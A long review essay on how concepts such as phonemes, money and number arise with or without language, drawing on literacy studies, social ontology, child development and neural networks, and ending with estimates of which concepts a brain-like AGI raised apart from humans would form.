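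The groups were not perfectly matched, since those who knew pinyin were 16 years younger on average and had three more years of schooling. But three years of other lessons seem unlikely to quadruple someone's score, and many of the Portuguese readers had little schooling. Chinese should also have made the task easy, since its syllables begin with at most one consonant and many words differ only in that consonant.

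The exceptions fit the same explanation. The best of the character readers, who got nine of the ten made-up words right, had learned a little pinyin from her son. Two people in the other group had forgotten so much pinyin that they had to sound out each letter, but they still got 17 of 20 items right. The alphabet seems to be scaffolding rather than cement, in the terms Apperly and colleagues use for language, because people can keep the concept after losing the skill that gave it to them.

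Japanese children first learn kana, in which most symbols stand for syllables. *The relationships between segmental analysis and alphabetic literacy* (Morais, Alegria and Content, 1987) reports that Japanese first graders are well behind American ones in phoneme awareness, but do fairly well by fourth grade. Kana may eventually help them, because it has separate symbols for vowels and one consonant, and small marks that distinguish syllables like "ga" and "ka".

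### Syllables and rhymes

People who cannot read do much better with larger units of sound. In a related study that Morais and colleagues describe, 12 illiterate adults had to reverse the order of two sounds or two syllables. They were right 9% of the time with single sounds and 48% with syllables. This suggests that they understood the task and could break speech into parts, but not into phonemes.

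Morais, Bertelson and colleagues (1986) tested new groups and found the same pattern. Illiterate adults were better at removing or detecting a syllable than a consonant, and did fairly well at detecting rhymes, though readers still did better. The two groups did not differ at breaking up a melody, which the researchers take as a sign of similar general ability, but this evidence is weak because both groups did badly. Bertelson, De Gelder and colleagues (1989) found that illiterate adults in Brazil had some success judging rhymes and removing a vowel that formed a syllable by itself.

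Noticing a rhyme doesn't seem to require the concept of a phoneme, since "cat" and "hat" sound alike as wholes. The review *Language and Reading* reports that young children who are excellent at matching rhymes score very poorly at manipulating the sounds. Early awareness of rhyme also doesn't improve predictions of how well children will later read words.

Nonreaders may still use phonemes without knowing it. When the illiterate adults in the 1986 study tried to remember pictures, their recall depended on whether the pictures' names sounded alike, so they stored something about the sounds of words. *The graphical basis of phones and phonemes* (2007) points out that everyone who finds it obvious that speech consists of phonemes learned an alphabet as a child, so the idea may come from letters and not from speech. Slips of the tongue such as "par cark" for "car park" are evidence against this,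 because they would be odd if the brain planned speech only in whole syllables. But most of the people whose slips linguists have collected could probably read. The experiments with nonreaders test for the concept of a phoneme, which people can lack even if their brains use phonemes when they talk.

### Does phoneme awareness come before reading or after it?

Many psychologists think that phoneme awareness helps children learn to read, which seems to be the opposite of what the Portuguese and Chinese studies found. The best-known evidence is a 1983 study by Lynette Bradley and Peter Bryant. As Read and colleagues summarize it, children who were better at recognizing shared sounds before they could read were better at reading and spelling three years later, even after adjusting for intelligence and memory. Training in recognizing sounds put children about four months ahead over two years.

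Morais and colleagues question the training result because some of the children had practiced with letters as well as sounds. Those who practiced only with sounds were not significantly ahead of children who had spent the time sorting words by meaning.

They find clearer evidence in a smaller experiment by Rebecca Treiman and Jonathan Baron, who taught children to split spoken syllables such as "hem" into "h" and "em". The children then learned to read H, EM and HEM, along with an unrelated syllable. These children found HEM easier than the unrelated syllable because they could work it out from its parts. Children who had only repeated the syllables aloud found HEM harder, apparently because it looked confusingly like H and EM.

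So learning to read and becoming aware of phonemes probably help each other. A child doesn't need phoneme awareness to start reading lessons, but the lessons draw her attention to phonemes, and noticing phonemes then helps her make sense of the letters.

People can also get better at removing consonants without learning letters. Morais, Content and colleagues (1988) asked 12 illiterate adults to remove the first consonant from made-up words and told them after every answer whether they were right. Nine improved quickly. One of the character readers in Beijing went from one correct answer to ten out of ten on a second attempt. These people may have grasped the idea of a phoneme or found a trick, such as starting to speak slightly later in the word. Children who learn to remove consonants this way barely improve at counting sounds or at sorting words by the sounds they share, which suggests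 a trick. Some kindergarteners have excellent phoneme awareness before any reading lessons, but they often answer with the names of letters, so they have probably picked up part of the alphabet at home.

At least one person must have formed the concept without an alphabet, because somebody had to invent the first one. This seems to have been a rare achievement. Liberman, Shankweiler and colleagues (1974), in *Explicit Syllable and Phoneme Segmentation in the Young Child*, note that the alphabet was the last kind of writing to appear, developed out of a script for syllables, and was apparently invented only once.

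This history makes the phoneme an unusually strong case of a concept that depends on teaching. People who lack number words usually live in a society with little use for exact numbers, and deaf children who learn a language late have missed years of conversation. An illiterate Portuguese factory worker has had ordinary conversation and company, but she has not learned to use an alphabet, which teachers deliberately pass on to people who can already talk. In China, one generation learned an alphabet at school because the curriculum changed in 1958, while the generation before had not.

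### How reading changes the brain

Ventura (2014) points out in *Let's face it* that writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution has not had time to produce a brain system for reading. Yet in readers of every script, written words activate much the same small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, toward the back, called the visual word form area. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen's theory of cortical recycling holds that new cultural skills take over parts of the brain that evolved for something similar, such as recognizing objects. The older function limits what people can easily learn, and it does not disappear entirely.

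In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues used functional MRI to scan 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults, and 31 had gone to school as children. The better people could read, the more strongly their word form area responded to writing. Almost all the changes that came with reading also appeared in people who had learned as adults.

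Reading also changed how the brain responded to speech. When people listened to sentences, the planum temporale, a region near the main hearing area that helps process speech sounds, was about twice as active in readers as in illiterate people. Dehaene and colleagues think this may reflect phoneme awareness, but no task in the scanner required people to manipulate phonemes. When readers judged whether a spoken item was a real word, the word form area also became active, although there was nothing to read.

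Attention to phonemes may shape how the brain responds to writing. Boltzmann and Rüsseler (2013), in *Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults*, describe an experiment in which adults learned an artificial script. Those told to link parts of each character with phonemes later showed an early brain response to the characters mainly on the left, as with ordinary words, while those told to learn each character as a whole showed it mainly on the right.

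### Does reading take territory from faces?

If reading takes over part of the visual brain, it might impair whatever that part did before. In Dehaene's study, faces activated the word form area more in illiterate people than in readers from similar backgrounds. The effect was modest and not statistically reliable across all 63 people, and the places that responded most strongly to faces were unaffected. Reading seemed only to keep the face response from spreading into the surrounding area.

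Comparing group averages can also make neighboring brain regions seem to overlap. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, avoided this by following individual children. They scanned ten six-year-olds six times, from the end of kindergarten through the first year of school, and eight of them again a year later. The children looked at words, numbers, objects, houses, faces and bodies while watching for the cartoon character Waldo. At the start, none could read more than seven words a minute, but by the end of the school year they averaged 33.

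A response to words emerged within the first few months of school. Earlier scans showed that, before the children could read, the same spots had responded weakly to tools. These spots were close to the areas for faces but separate from them. They kept their response to tools while gaining a stronger one to words. Responses to faces stayed largely stable, although they grew in the right hemisphere as reading improved. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues now think that learning to read recruits parts of the brain that are not yet strongly specialized and leaves established responses intact.

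A large study in India, *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), challenged the idea of competition more directly. The researchers scanned people who ranged from illiterate to highly literate. Reading did not reduce the response to other kinds of images, and the activity patterns for text and faces were more alike in readers than in nonreaders. One of the researchers, Falk Huettig, says in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* that the word form area is "overlaid" on its neighbors and does not take space from them.

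These people had not been assigned to learn to read, but two experiments assigned learners at random. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* compared five-year-olds taught either reading or spoken language, and found no clear tradeoff between words and faces. *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates* describes reading lessons for adults in two villages near Lucknow, in northern India, and reports changes in how the visual cortex communicates with deeper parts of the brain. But 18 of the 51 volunteers did not complete the scans, and the researchers measured brains at rest, so they couldn't tell whether faces lost any territory. The newer evidence suggests that learning to read takes little or no territory from the face areas, though it may affect where they expand as children grow.

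### Telling "b" from "d"

Learning to read seems to change how the visual system handles mirror images. People and other primates readily treat an object and its mirror image as the same thing, which is useful because a cup is still the same cup from the other side. This tendency, called mirror invariance, makes it harder to learn to tell "b" from "d". Pegado, Nakamura and Hannagan (2014), in *How does literacy break mirror invariance in the visual system?*, suggest that it explains why beginners often write letters backward. After people learn to read, they stop treating mirrored strings of letters as the same, and to some extent they also get better at telling other mirrored shapes apart. There may be a drawback, since *A cultural side effect* reports that learning to read interferes with identifying familiar objects.

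Illiterate people do as well as readers on tasks with mirror images when they use vision to guide an action, but worse on purely visual tests. Handwriting may therefore help people tell "b" from "d", because the hand moves differently for each. People who learn new letters by writing them by hand are better at telling them from their mirror images than people who learn them by typing.

The kind of script matters for telling mirror images apart, as it does for phonemes. Tamil has no letters that are mirror images of each other, and people who have learned to read it still have trouble with this.

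## Can institutional concepts exist without collective acceptance?

People can talk all their lives without the concept of a phoneme, but they probably could not pay for things if nobody had any idea of payment. An institution such as money seems to exist only because people think about it in a certain way, so we have to ask what keeps it going as well as how a person comes to understand it.

### What makes a piece of paper money

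A knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, but nothing about the paper in a twenty-euro note enables it to buy bread. The philosopher John Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, says that the note has a status function, a function that a thing or person can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. Presidents and professors have status functions too. The rule behind them usually has the form

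X counts as Y in context C

For the banknote, X is a piece of paper with certain printing on it, Y is the status of a twenty-euro note, and C is the euro area. The paper and ink are physical, but people impose the status. That status gives the holder the right to pay with the note and gives someone who is owed twenty euros a duty to accept it as settling the debt. If everyone stopped accepting euros, those rights and duties would vanish, but the note could still burn or be used as a bookmark.

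People can also apply the formula to its own results. Some noises count as English sentences, some sentences count as promises, some promises count as contracts, and some contracts count as marriages. Searle thinks this is how such a simple rule can produce something as complicated as a legal system.

He allows for exceptions. A group that won't decide anything until Sally arrives has made her its boss without any existing rule. There may also be no object for X to refer to, since most money is now just a record in a bank's computer. In *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, Larue (2022) replies that these records are physical too, and that the money would be gone if every bank lost them.

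If people stopped accepting a banknote, it would still have been printed to be money. Adults disagree about how much this matters. In *Money on My Mind*, Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025) told 195 people a story in which American society collapses and the survivors trade with cigarettes or shells instead of dollars. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "This is money" from 1 to 6. The object used for trade averaged 4.48 and the one not used averaged 1.62. The dollar bill averaged 3.75, but opinions were split, with 37% of answers at 6 and 28% at 1. Even so, most people agreed that dollars no longer counted as money in the new society. The disagreement may therefore partly be about the word "money", which we also use for Roman coins in a museum.

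### Does money need language?

Searle thinks a tribe could have a language without money, but not money without a language. He argues that a banknote's status as money isn't visible in the paper, so it exists only if people represent the paper as having that status. In Larue's example, a dog looking at a dollar bill sees only paper and ink.

According to Searle, people create a status with a declaration, a speech act that makes something true by representing it as true. For example, a chairwoman adjourns a meeting by saying "The meeting is adjourned." The statement on American bills that they are legal tender works the same way. People then maintain the status by continuing to represent it, such as when they introduce someone as the president.

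This argument is weakest where it moves from representation to language. It shows a need for shared representations more clearly than a need for words. If everyone thinks of shells as money and treats them accordingly, it isn't obvious that anyone has to say so. Searle himself says that declarations need not be explicit, and Larue adds that symbolism in a broader sense than language might be enough. Language does make it easier for thousands of strangers to accept the same rule and to settle details such as who may print the notes.

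The nineteenth-century economist Carl Menger described how money could arise without any agreement. Suppose a farmer wants shoes, but the shoemaker doesn't want wheat. The farmer might trade his wheat for salt he doesn't need, because he expects the shoemaker to take salt. As more people do this, accepting salt becomes safer, until it is money without anyone having decided that it should be. Tieffenbach (2010), in *Searle and Menger on Money*, treats this as a counterexample to Searle's claim that institutions require collective intentions. However, she argues that Menger's account, in which traders act only from self-interest, can't explain the rights and duties that come with money. For example, a creditor who refuses legal tender may be breaking a rule, whereas a trader who turns down salt just loses a sale.

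Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks developed a more general theory, in which institutions are rules that solve coordination problems. Larue gives the example of two tribes that have two hunting grounds and can't both hunt in the same place at once. Give each tribe 1 point if they choose different grounds and 0 if they choose the same one:

| | Second tribe goes north | Second tribe goes south |
|---|---|---|
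| First tribe goes north | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| First tribe goes south | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The tribes need some way to settle on one of two good outcomes. They could follow the rule that whoever reaches a ground first hunts there. Once each tribe expects the other to follow this rule, neither gains by breaking it. Money works similarly, because I accept your coins if I expect others to accept them from me. On this theory, people need the right expectations about one another, but they don't need to represent a coin as having a special status.

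Searle replied that rowers can coordinate their strokes without creating an institution, so the theory has to explain why only some solutions to coordination problems are institutions. He also objected that federal institutions create and enforce American property rights. This objection is less convincing, because enforcement also depends on officials expecting one another to do their jobs. Larue points out that how an institution began is a separate question from what it is, so Menger could be right about the first money even if Searle is right about the euro.

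Some social facts don't depend on anyone accepting them. Amie Thomasson, in *Social Entities*, counts a housing market crisis as a social fact, and such a crisis can begin before anyone notices. Brian Epstein (2018), in *Social Ontology*, describes the field as the study of entities that arise from social interaction, which would include recessions as well as things people have agreed on. A country could be in a recession even if nobody there had the concept. Searle replied, in *Making the Social World* (2010), that recessions are a consequence of institutional facts and carry no rights or duties of their own. That seems right, but it means his formula covers only part of the social world.

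### Understanding without accepting

An anthropologist can learn which shells a community uses as money, what they buy and when people refuse them, without accepting one as payment. The anthropologist needs only enough evidence to have the concept, even though the institution itself depends on the community's acceptance or, in Guala and Hindriks's view, its expectations.

Noyes, Dunham and Keil, in *Subjectivity and Social Constitution*, use dollar bills to illustrate that what counts as money can depend on people's practices without being a matter of opinion. If foreigners saw how Americans use the bills and denied that the bills were money, they would arguably be wrong. But if the bills washed up on a foreign shore and people there used them as coasters, the bills might no longer be money.

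Children seem to understand part of this. Researchers told 90 children aged 5 to 10 about islanders who put things Americans distinguish, such as police officers and judges, in a single category. When asked whether the islanders were "maybe right", the children usually said no for institutional categories and for animals such as turtles and frogs. They were less sure about objects such as hammers and screwdrivers. They apparently thought people could be mistaken about what a police officer is.

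### How children learn what money is

Young children are in the opposite position to the anthropologist, because they take part in buying and selling before they understand it. *The Effects of Activating the Money Concept on Perseverance* (Trzcińska and Sekścińska, 2016) summarizes the stages found in Italian and Polish children. At four or five, children know that people pay in shops, but they think one coin buys one thing. At five or six, they think a bigger coin or note is worth more. By about seven, they start to judge value by the number on the coin or note, and by nine they can exchange a note for the right coins. They begin to understand profit at around 11.

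Much of learning about money is arithmetic, but children also have to learn what people accept as money. In a study of 24 children aged six to eight in Warsaw, every child knew that money is for paying or buying. But when asked to pick out the money people now use in Poland, 54% included old money that had gone out of circulation in 1997, and 21% included Monopoly money. The old money had once been real and presumably still looked real, so to rule it out, a child had to know that people no longer accepted it.

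Children understand much earlier that rules apply within a particular activity. In a 2008 study by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, two- and three-year-olds learned a simple game, then a puppet joined in and made a mistake. Children of both ages objected or corrected the puppet more often than when the same action was not a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly.

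Emily Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009) found something similar in pretend play. Three-year-olds protested when a puppet that had joined a pretend game used an object for its real purpose, but not when the puppet hadn't joined. In a second experiment, one object had different pretend identities in two games, and children protested when the puppet mixed them up. This pattern looks very much like "X counts as Y in context C".

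But a child can enforce a rule without knowing what makes it binding. In a 2018 study, Alexander Noyes, Frank Keil and Yarrow Dunham tested whether children think money works because of the object itself or because people agree that it does. They described communities that had stopped using an object and asked whether one person could still use it. An ordinary tool would still work, but money should not. Young children thought that an unfamiliar currency could still buy things. Noyes told the Yale Daily News that children don't robustly understand the difference until they are eight or nine.

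In *Institutional Actors*, Noyes, Keil and Dunham then studied people's roles. They told 120 children aged 4 to 11 about islanders with various jobs. In the story, the islanders decided that other people would do each job, and the experimenter asked whether someone who used to do it still could. Older children usually said that a former rule-maker could no longer make rules. But about half the time, they said that a former healer could no longer heal people, perhaps because they took "can" to mean "is allowed to".

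A second study avoided this problem by having 90 children aged four to nine judge whether the action would still have the same result. For example, they judged whether a former officiant's speech would still make two islanders count as best friends, and whether a former joke-teller's joke would still make people laugh. The table shows how often children said that the action would no longer work.

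| Age | Actions that depend on recognition | Ordinary actions |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 32% | 28% |
| 6–7 | 41% | 16% |
| 8–9 | 77% | 8% |

The youngest children did not clearly distinguish the two kinds of action, while 20 of the 30 oldest distinguished them on most questions. One job was to sign special paper so that people would accept it as money, and the results were similar to those for the best-friend ceremony.

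The task was demanding because children had to remember an invented job and a change in who held it. Younger children might also have tended to say yes whatever the question. However, Noyes and colleagues found a similar change with age when the less mature answer was no. They asked another 90 children aged four to nine whether one kind of thing could change into another, such as a police officer into a judge, if everyone decided it should. Younger children did not treat institutional categories as dependent on people's decisions. In a warm-up question, only half of all the children accepted that wearing pajamas to school every day could become fine if everyone decided so.

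The evidence is still thin. Dunham (2026), in *The emergence of "institutional" cognition*, calls empirical work on how people think about institutions sparse, and the children in these experiments on agreement were American. But the results suggest that children don't quickly learn what money depends on, even after years of hearing about it and using it. Most children have probably never seen a currency stop working, so the idea that a coin's power to buy things is in the coin itself works well enough for them.

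### What can a learner find out by watching?

Someone who watched a market for long enough could learn which objects people accept as payment and how much each is worth relative to the others. Homesigners in Nicaragua use money without sharing a conventional language with the people they buy from, so using money day to day evidently doesn't require much verbal explanation.

In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that people have an intuitive theory for learning about institutions, which they use alongside theory of mind to explain what someone does by their role and its rules. On Jara-Ettinger and Dunham's account, this theory emerges early in childhood and has precursors in other social species, though only humans have the full version.

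A patient observer could also tell when people are following a rule rather than a habit, because people complain when a man jumps a queue but not when he skips his morning coffee. The observer might even discover that money depends on acceptance, by seeing shops refuse a note they took the week before, although the paper hasn't changed.

Powers that nobody uses while the observer is watching are much harder to discover. A president who never vetoes a law still has the right to do so, and a promise about next year may have no visible effect until then. The observer would have to wait until the power is used or the promise comes due, or learn about it from someone who knows.

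Behavior can also mislead an observer about the rule itself. Larue discusses the philosopher Barry Smith's example of a forger whose dollar bills nobody can tell from real ones. People accept the forged bills and spend them again, so an observer would reasonably conclude that they are money. To learn that they are fakes, the observer would need to know who is allowed to print money and where these bills came from. The observer can't learn who is allowed to print money by examining the bills, because people usually settle that by saying it or writing it down.

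## What do artificial systems learn without human language?

It would be unethical to raise a child without language to see which concepts she forms, but researchers can train a neural network without it because they choose everything the network learns from. They can also train the same network again with words added and compare the results.

A network trained on images without text can still pick up human culture. Photographs on the web show what people thought was worth photographing, and many contain signs or labels. Researchers also usually choose the categories they test a network on. So we need to know where a network's images came from, as well as whether it learned from any text.

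### Pictures without captions

CLIP, a widely used vision model, learns to match pictures with their captions. DINO learns from pictures alone, by training to respond similarly to different views of the same picture. This method is called self-supervision because it needs no labels from people.

Xie and Alanwar report that self-supervised vision models now match those trained with language. They cite *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), in which Fan, Tong and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same two billion web images but gave captions only to the CLIP models. The team then connected each model to a language model and tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures. The models trained without captions kept improving with size, while the CLIP models leveled off. With at least five billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), the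 models trained without captions could do better on average.

The vision models did well even on questions about writing, because many of their training images contained text. When the researchers trained a smaller model on only the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, its average score on such questions rose from 26.8 to 40.4, compared with 36.1 for CLIP. So although the models learned without captions, they still learned from written language. The language model that answered the questions had also learned from text. The results show that the vision models picked up the information needed for the answers, but not that they had the concepts on their own.

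Captions seem to matter more when there are fewer pictures. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one network with captions and one without on the same 10 million images, then tested both with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to guess a category from a network's internal activity while the network stays fixed. A high score means that the information is there and easy to extract, but not that the network groups things that way, because the probe learns the categories from human labels.

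| What the probe had to identify | Trained with captions | Trained without captions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Captions helped a lot with cars and birds, presumably because different names draw attention to small differences between things that look alike. They didn't help with flowers, perhaps because color is more useful for telling flowers apart, and the network without captions was especially sensitive to color. This fits the claim that names help a learner form some categories sooner. Fan and colleagues' question-answering tests don't show whether training on two billion pictures would make up for the lack of car names.

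Networks can also learn to act without words. Xie and Alanwar describe V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from more than a million hours of video and then from fewer than 62 hours of robot video. It could then use robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, with a success rate of 65% to 80%. Another model learned to plan in sequences of images and did better on spatial tasks than models that planned in text.

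### Video from a child's point of view

A baby sees far fewer things than a web-trained network does, and sees them less clearly. To approximate this, researchers have trained networks on video from head cameras worn by young children.

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used 868 hours of such video from 34 children, without the sound, to train a world model, a system that represents how its environment works and predicts what comes next. During training, the model received one frame and a tenth of another frame from less than half a second later. It had to fill in the rest of the later frame, which required it to learn how things move.

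The researchers tested whether the model could pick out an object by digitally shifting one small patch of it and having the model predict the rest of the scene. The parts that moved with the patch in the prediction counted as the same object. The model could judge which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time. It was nearly perfect on most tests of what happens when a hand moves objects that touch or support one another. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

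So a network can learn part of core knowledge about objects from a few months of visual experience, without any words. But the tests covered only very short events and didn't check whether the model tracked hidden objects, as infants do.

The learning method mattered as well as the video. V-JEPA 2 did well on the physical tests after its usual training, but poorly when Aw and colleagues trained it on the children's video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, suggests that learners may need more than sight. That may be true of harder problems, but one network's failure would be weak evidence for it, since another network may succeed with the same video.

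Other researchers have added the parents' speech. Xie and Alanwar cite a network that learned to match words with objects, including new examples, from 61 hours of one child's video and sound. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to prepare data from two more children, so that researchers could repeat the test.

In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) examined a network trained on one child's video and speech and found units that responded to objects never named in the transcripts, such as rugs. Their method found units for just under half of 200 kinds of object, but it also found units for about 28% in an untrained copy of the network, so many of the matches may be accidental. The researchers also decided what each unit represented using CLIP, which was itself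 trained on images paired with text, so their method still relied on language.

Speech seems to help networks learn visual categories. In a simulation of toddlers playing with a caregiver, *Caregiver Talk Shapes Toddler Vision* (2023) found that a network recognized categories better if the caregiver sometimes named the toys. But *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) cites work in which networks developed broad visual categories without speech, using only video recorded from children's point of view. The video still showed homes full of toys and furniture that people had designed and arranged.

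### Position and direction in a toy world

Training a system in an artificial world can remove most of this culture. In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, Fang (2026) had an agent move at random through an empty room made of grid squares. The agent saw only nearby squares, and its world model learned to predict how each action would change the model's internal representation of the view.

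A linear probe of that representation was 64.7% accurate at identifying which of four directions the agent was facing. Guessing would be 25% accurate, but a probe of an untrained network was 54.7% accurate, because even random connections pass on some information about the view. Training therefore added only ten percentage points.

Fang also used representational similarity analysis, which tests whether things that are alike in the world are also alike inside the network. For every pair of 500 moments, Fang measured how similar the network's two internal states were and how close together the agent's two positions were:

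similarity of positions = 1 / (1 + columns apart + rows apart)

Two adjacent squares score 1/2, and two squares three steps apart in a line score 1/4. If closer positions always produced more similar network states, the rank correlation between these scores and the similarity of the states would be 1. It was 0.144 after training, compared with 0.029 for an untrained network, so the network developed something like a very rough map. In a larger room, training didn't improve its representation of position.

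### Approximate or exact number?

Studies from 2019 and 2021 found units that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots, first in networks trained to recognize objects and then in untrained networks. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, found that training adds little to the basic ability to compare numbers of dots. A simple classifier reading a network's internal activity picked the larger of two groups of dots 84.5% of the time if the network was untrained and 85.4% if it had learned from photographs.

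Training mattered more when number and proportion conflicted. The classifier had to pick the group with the higher proportion of white dots, even though the other group had more white dots in total. It was right 49.9% of the time with the untrained network, which is no better than guessing, and 60.6% with the trained one. Further measurements showed that networks trained without labels also learned to represent number and proportion more separately.

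D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, measured how precise such representations become. They trained networks to compress and reproduce 50,000 images, each with 1 to 50 black squares, then fitted a simple formula that estimated the number of squares from the compressed version. For the best network, the estimates were off by 1.71 on average. As we would expect from an approximate number system, the error grew with the number of squares, and the network's Weber fraction was 0.11, close to that of human adults.

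The network could use up to 5,000 nats of memory (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), and recording the position and size of every square in the fullest images takes only about 511. But a record of where things are is not yet a representation of how many there are, as with the Australian children who rebuilt patterns of counters from memory. A more complicated formula might have recovered the exact number, but then the formula, rather than the network, would arguably have done the counting.

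Perhaps networks represent number exactly only when their task requires it. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) had two networks play a game. One received a picture of one to five dots and sent a string of symbols to the other, which had to choose a picture with the same number of dots. The networks started with no shared code but eventually succeeded about 95% of the time, even when the dots were arranged differently in the two pictures. The researchers saw similar results when they trained the networks on up to 20 dots.

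When a picture had more dots than any in training, the sender usually reused its signal for the largest number it had trained on. The networks had a signal for each familiar number but no rule for making the next one, which a counting list gives a child. The game also rewarded exact matches, so its designers had already decided that exact number mattered. The networks' image processor seems to have come from CLIP, which learned from captions, so the test didn't exclude human language. *Math Takes Two* (2026) proposes a test of whether the need to communicate can move agents from approximate to exact number without human symbols.

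No network described here developed exact numbers of any size without being taught. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) found that even in a robot model that learned numbers up to ten, the internal representation became less precise as the numbers grew.

### Language without senses

Researchers can also study the reverse case, systems that have language but no senses. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested three of OpenAI's older models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models rated how similar two colors were based on their web color codes, and how similar two musical pitches were based on their frequencies. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 for color and 0.92 for pitch. The models did less well with timbre, the quality that distinguishes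 a violin from a flute, where the best correlation was 0.42.

In another test, the models chose one of 15 names for each of 330 colors, in English or Russian. With Russian prompts, GPT-4 divided the blues into *goluboy* and *siniy*, as Russian speakers do. It applied *goluboy* to 33 colors and *siniy* to 18, while Russian speakers applied them to 26 and 29. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, but GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, made a similar distinction, so images are apparently not necessary to learn it.

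The same GPT-4 model had learned both languages' color conventions and followed whichever one the prompt called for, so this result isn't evidence that Russian changed how it represents color. The result does show that a system can learn roughly where a community divides colors without seeing any, if sighted people have written enough about them. People born blind do something similar. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which participants born blind had learned from language what animals look like. They mostly agreed with sighted people, but agreed least about color.

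Some researchers think that language, vision and action lead to similar representations. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained an agent to carry out instructions such as "pick up the blue key" and compared how the agent and several language models grouped the instructions. In the language models that matched the agent most closely, 70% to 73% of an instruction's 15 nearest neighbors were the same as in the agent. But the instructions were in English and part of the agent's visual system had learned from labeled photographs, so people had already decided which objects and actions the agent should distinguish.

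### Learning and sharing new words

The color-naming networks described earlier invented their own words. Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, instead taught agents nonsense words such as *slithy* and *mimsy*, using a vision model trained without captions. The agents easily learned a word for one natural category, such as frogs, and could usually learn a word that covered two similar categories, but they did little better than chance when the two categories were very different. In a follow-up experiment, their success depended on how similar the two categories looked, and almost not at all on whether they were related in meaning.

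Infants may do better, since the nine-month-olds who learned *tacok* seemed to group objects that looked nothing alike. But the agents' main method stored a single average for each word, and an average of frogs and trucks, for example, resembles neither. Agents that remembered individual examples were better at choosing a picture to fit a word.

Agents that had learned from different examples also came to use the words in much the same way. Vera found that this was mostly because they shared a vision model, and that feedback from one another added little. Learners with similar vision may therefore need little discussion to agree on what counts as a frog.

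### How far does this apply to a brain-like learner?

As with pigeons, successes are more informative than failures. Since a network can pick out objects without language, a brain-like learner probably could too. But two algorithms can learn very different things from the same experience, as they did from the children's video.

Networks may produce results similar to those of brains without working like them. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* reports that networks trained without labels develop units that respond mainly to faces or to scenes, as some brain regions do, and that untrained networks don't do so reliably. But *Category selectivity observed in the human brain* concludes that this selectivity differs between brains and artificial networks. The simulation of Russian and English blues was closer to the brain, but it learned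 only a few colors.

Most of these networks also learned passively, from images chosen for them. A brain-like learner with a body could choose what to look at and handle, and might have its own reasons to care, for example, whether one of its nine tools was missing. We can infer little about such a learner from the lack of exact number in D'Amato's networks, because reproducing a picture never required them to output the number of squares in it.

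## Which concepts would a brain-like AGI raised outside human culture lack?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has described how a brain-like AGI might work. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and hippocampus, starts with almost no knowledge. It builds a world model from experience and uses it to plan. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It supplies drives such as hunger and curiosity, and rewards the learning subsystem for satisfying them. Squirrels and humans have similar learning subsystems but learn different things, partly because a squirrel's drives direct its attention to acorns and a human's to faces and voices.

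Concepts such as colleague and debt exist only in the learned world model, not in the steering subsystem. Byrnes suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict how the steering subsystem will react. This would let the thought of a colleague trigger an innate reaction such as shame. An AGI's simple drives could attach to learned concepts in the same way, so its concepts would affect what it can want.

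Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, and the Asterisk essay calls the theory of the brain behind it far from validated in its details. Today's leading models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they absorb concepts like money from human culture. Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to AGI, but many researchers disagree. He also doesn't assume that a brain-like AGI would grow up away from people. He suspects it might need a drive to attend to human activity or language, because curiosity alone could leave it studying the shapes of clouds forever.

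### Three upbringings

The table gives rough judgments of how likely each concept is to form within the equivalent of 100 years of human experience in three cases. In the first, a brain-like AGI grows up alone in a physical or simulated world without people or anything they made. In the second, several grow up together in such a world and can signal to one another, but have no human language. In the third, a brain-like AGI has access to human speech, text or teaching.

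| Concept | Alone | Among similar agents | With human speech, text or teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, and categories of things that look alike | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Positions relative to itself and to landmarks | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Exact numbers of any size | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| False beliefs in other minds | 10% | 80% | 95% |
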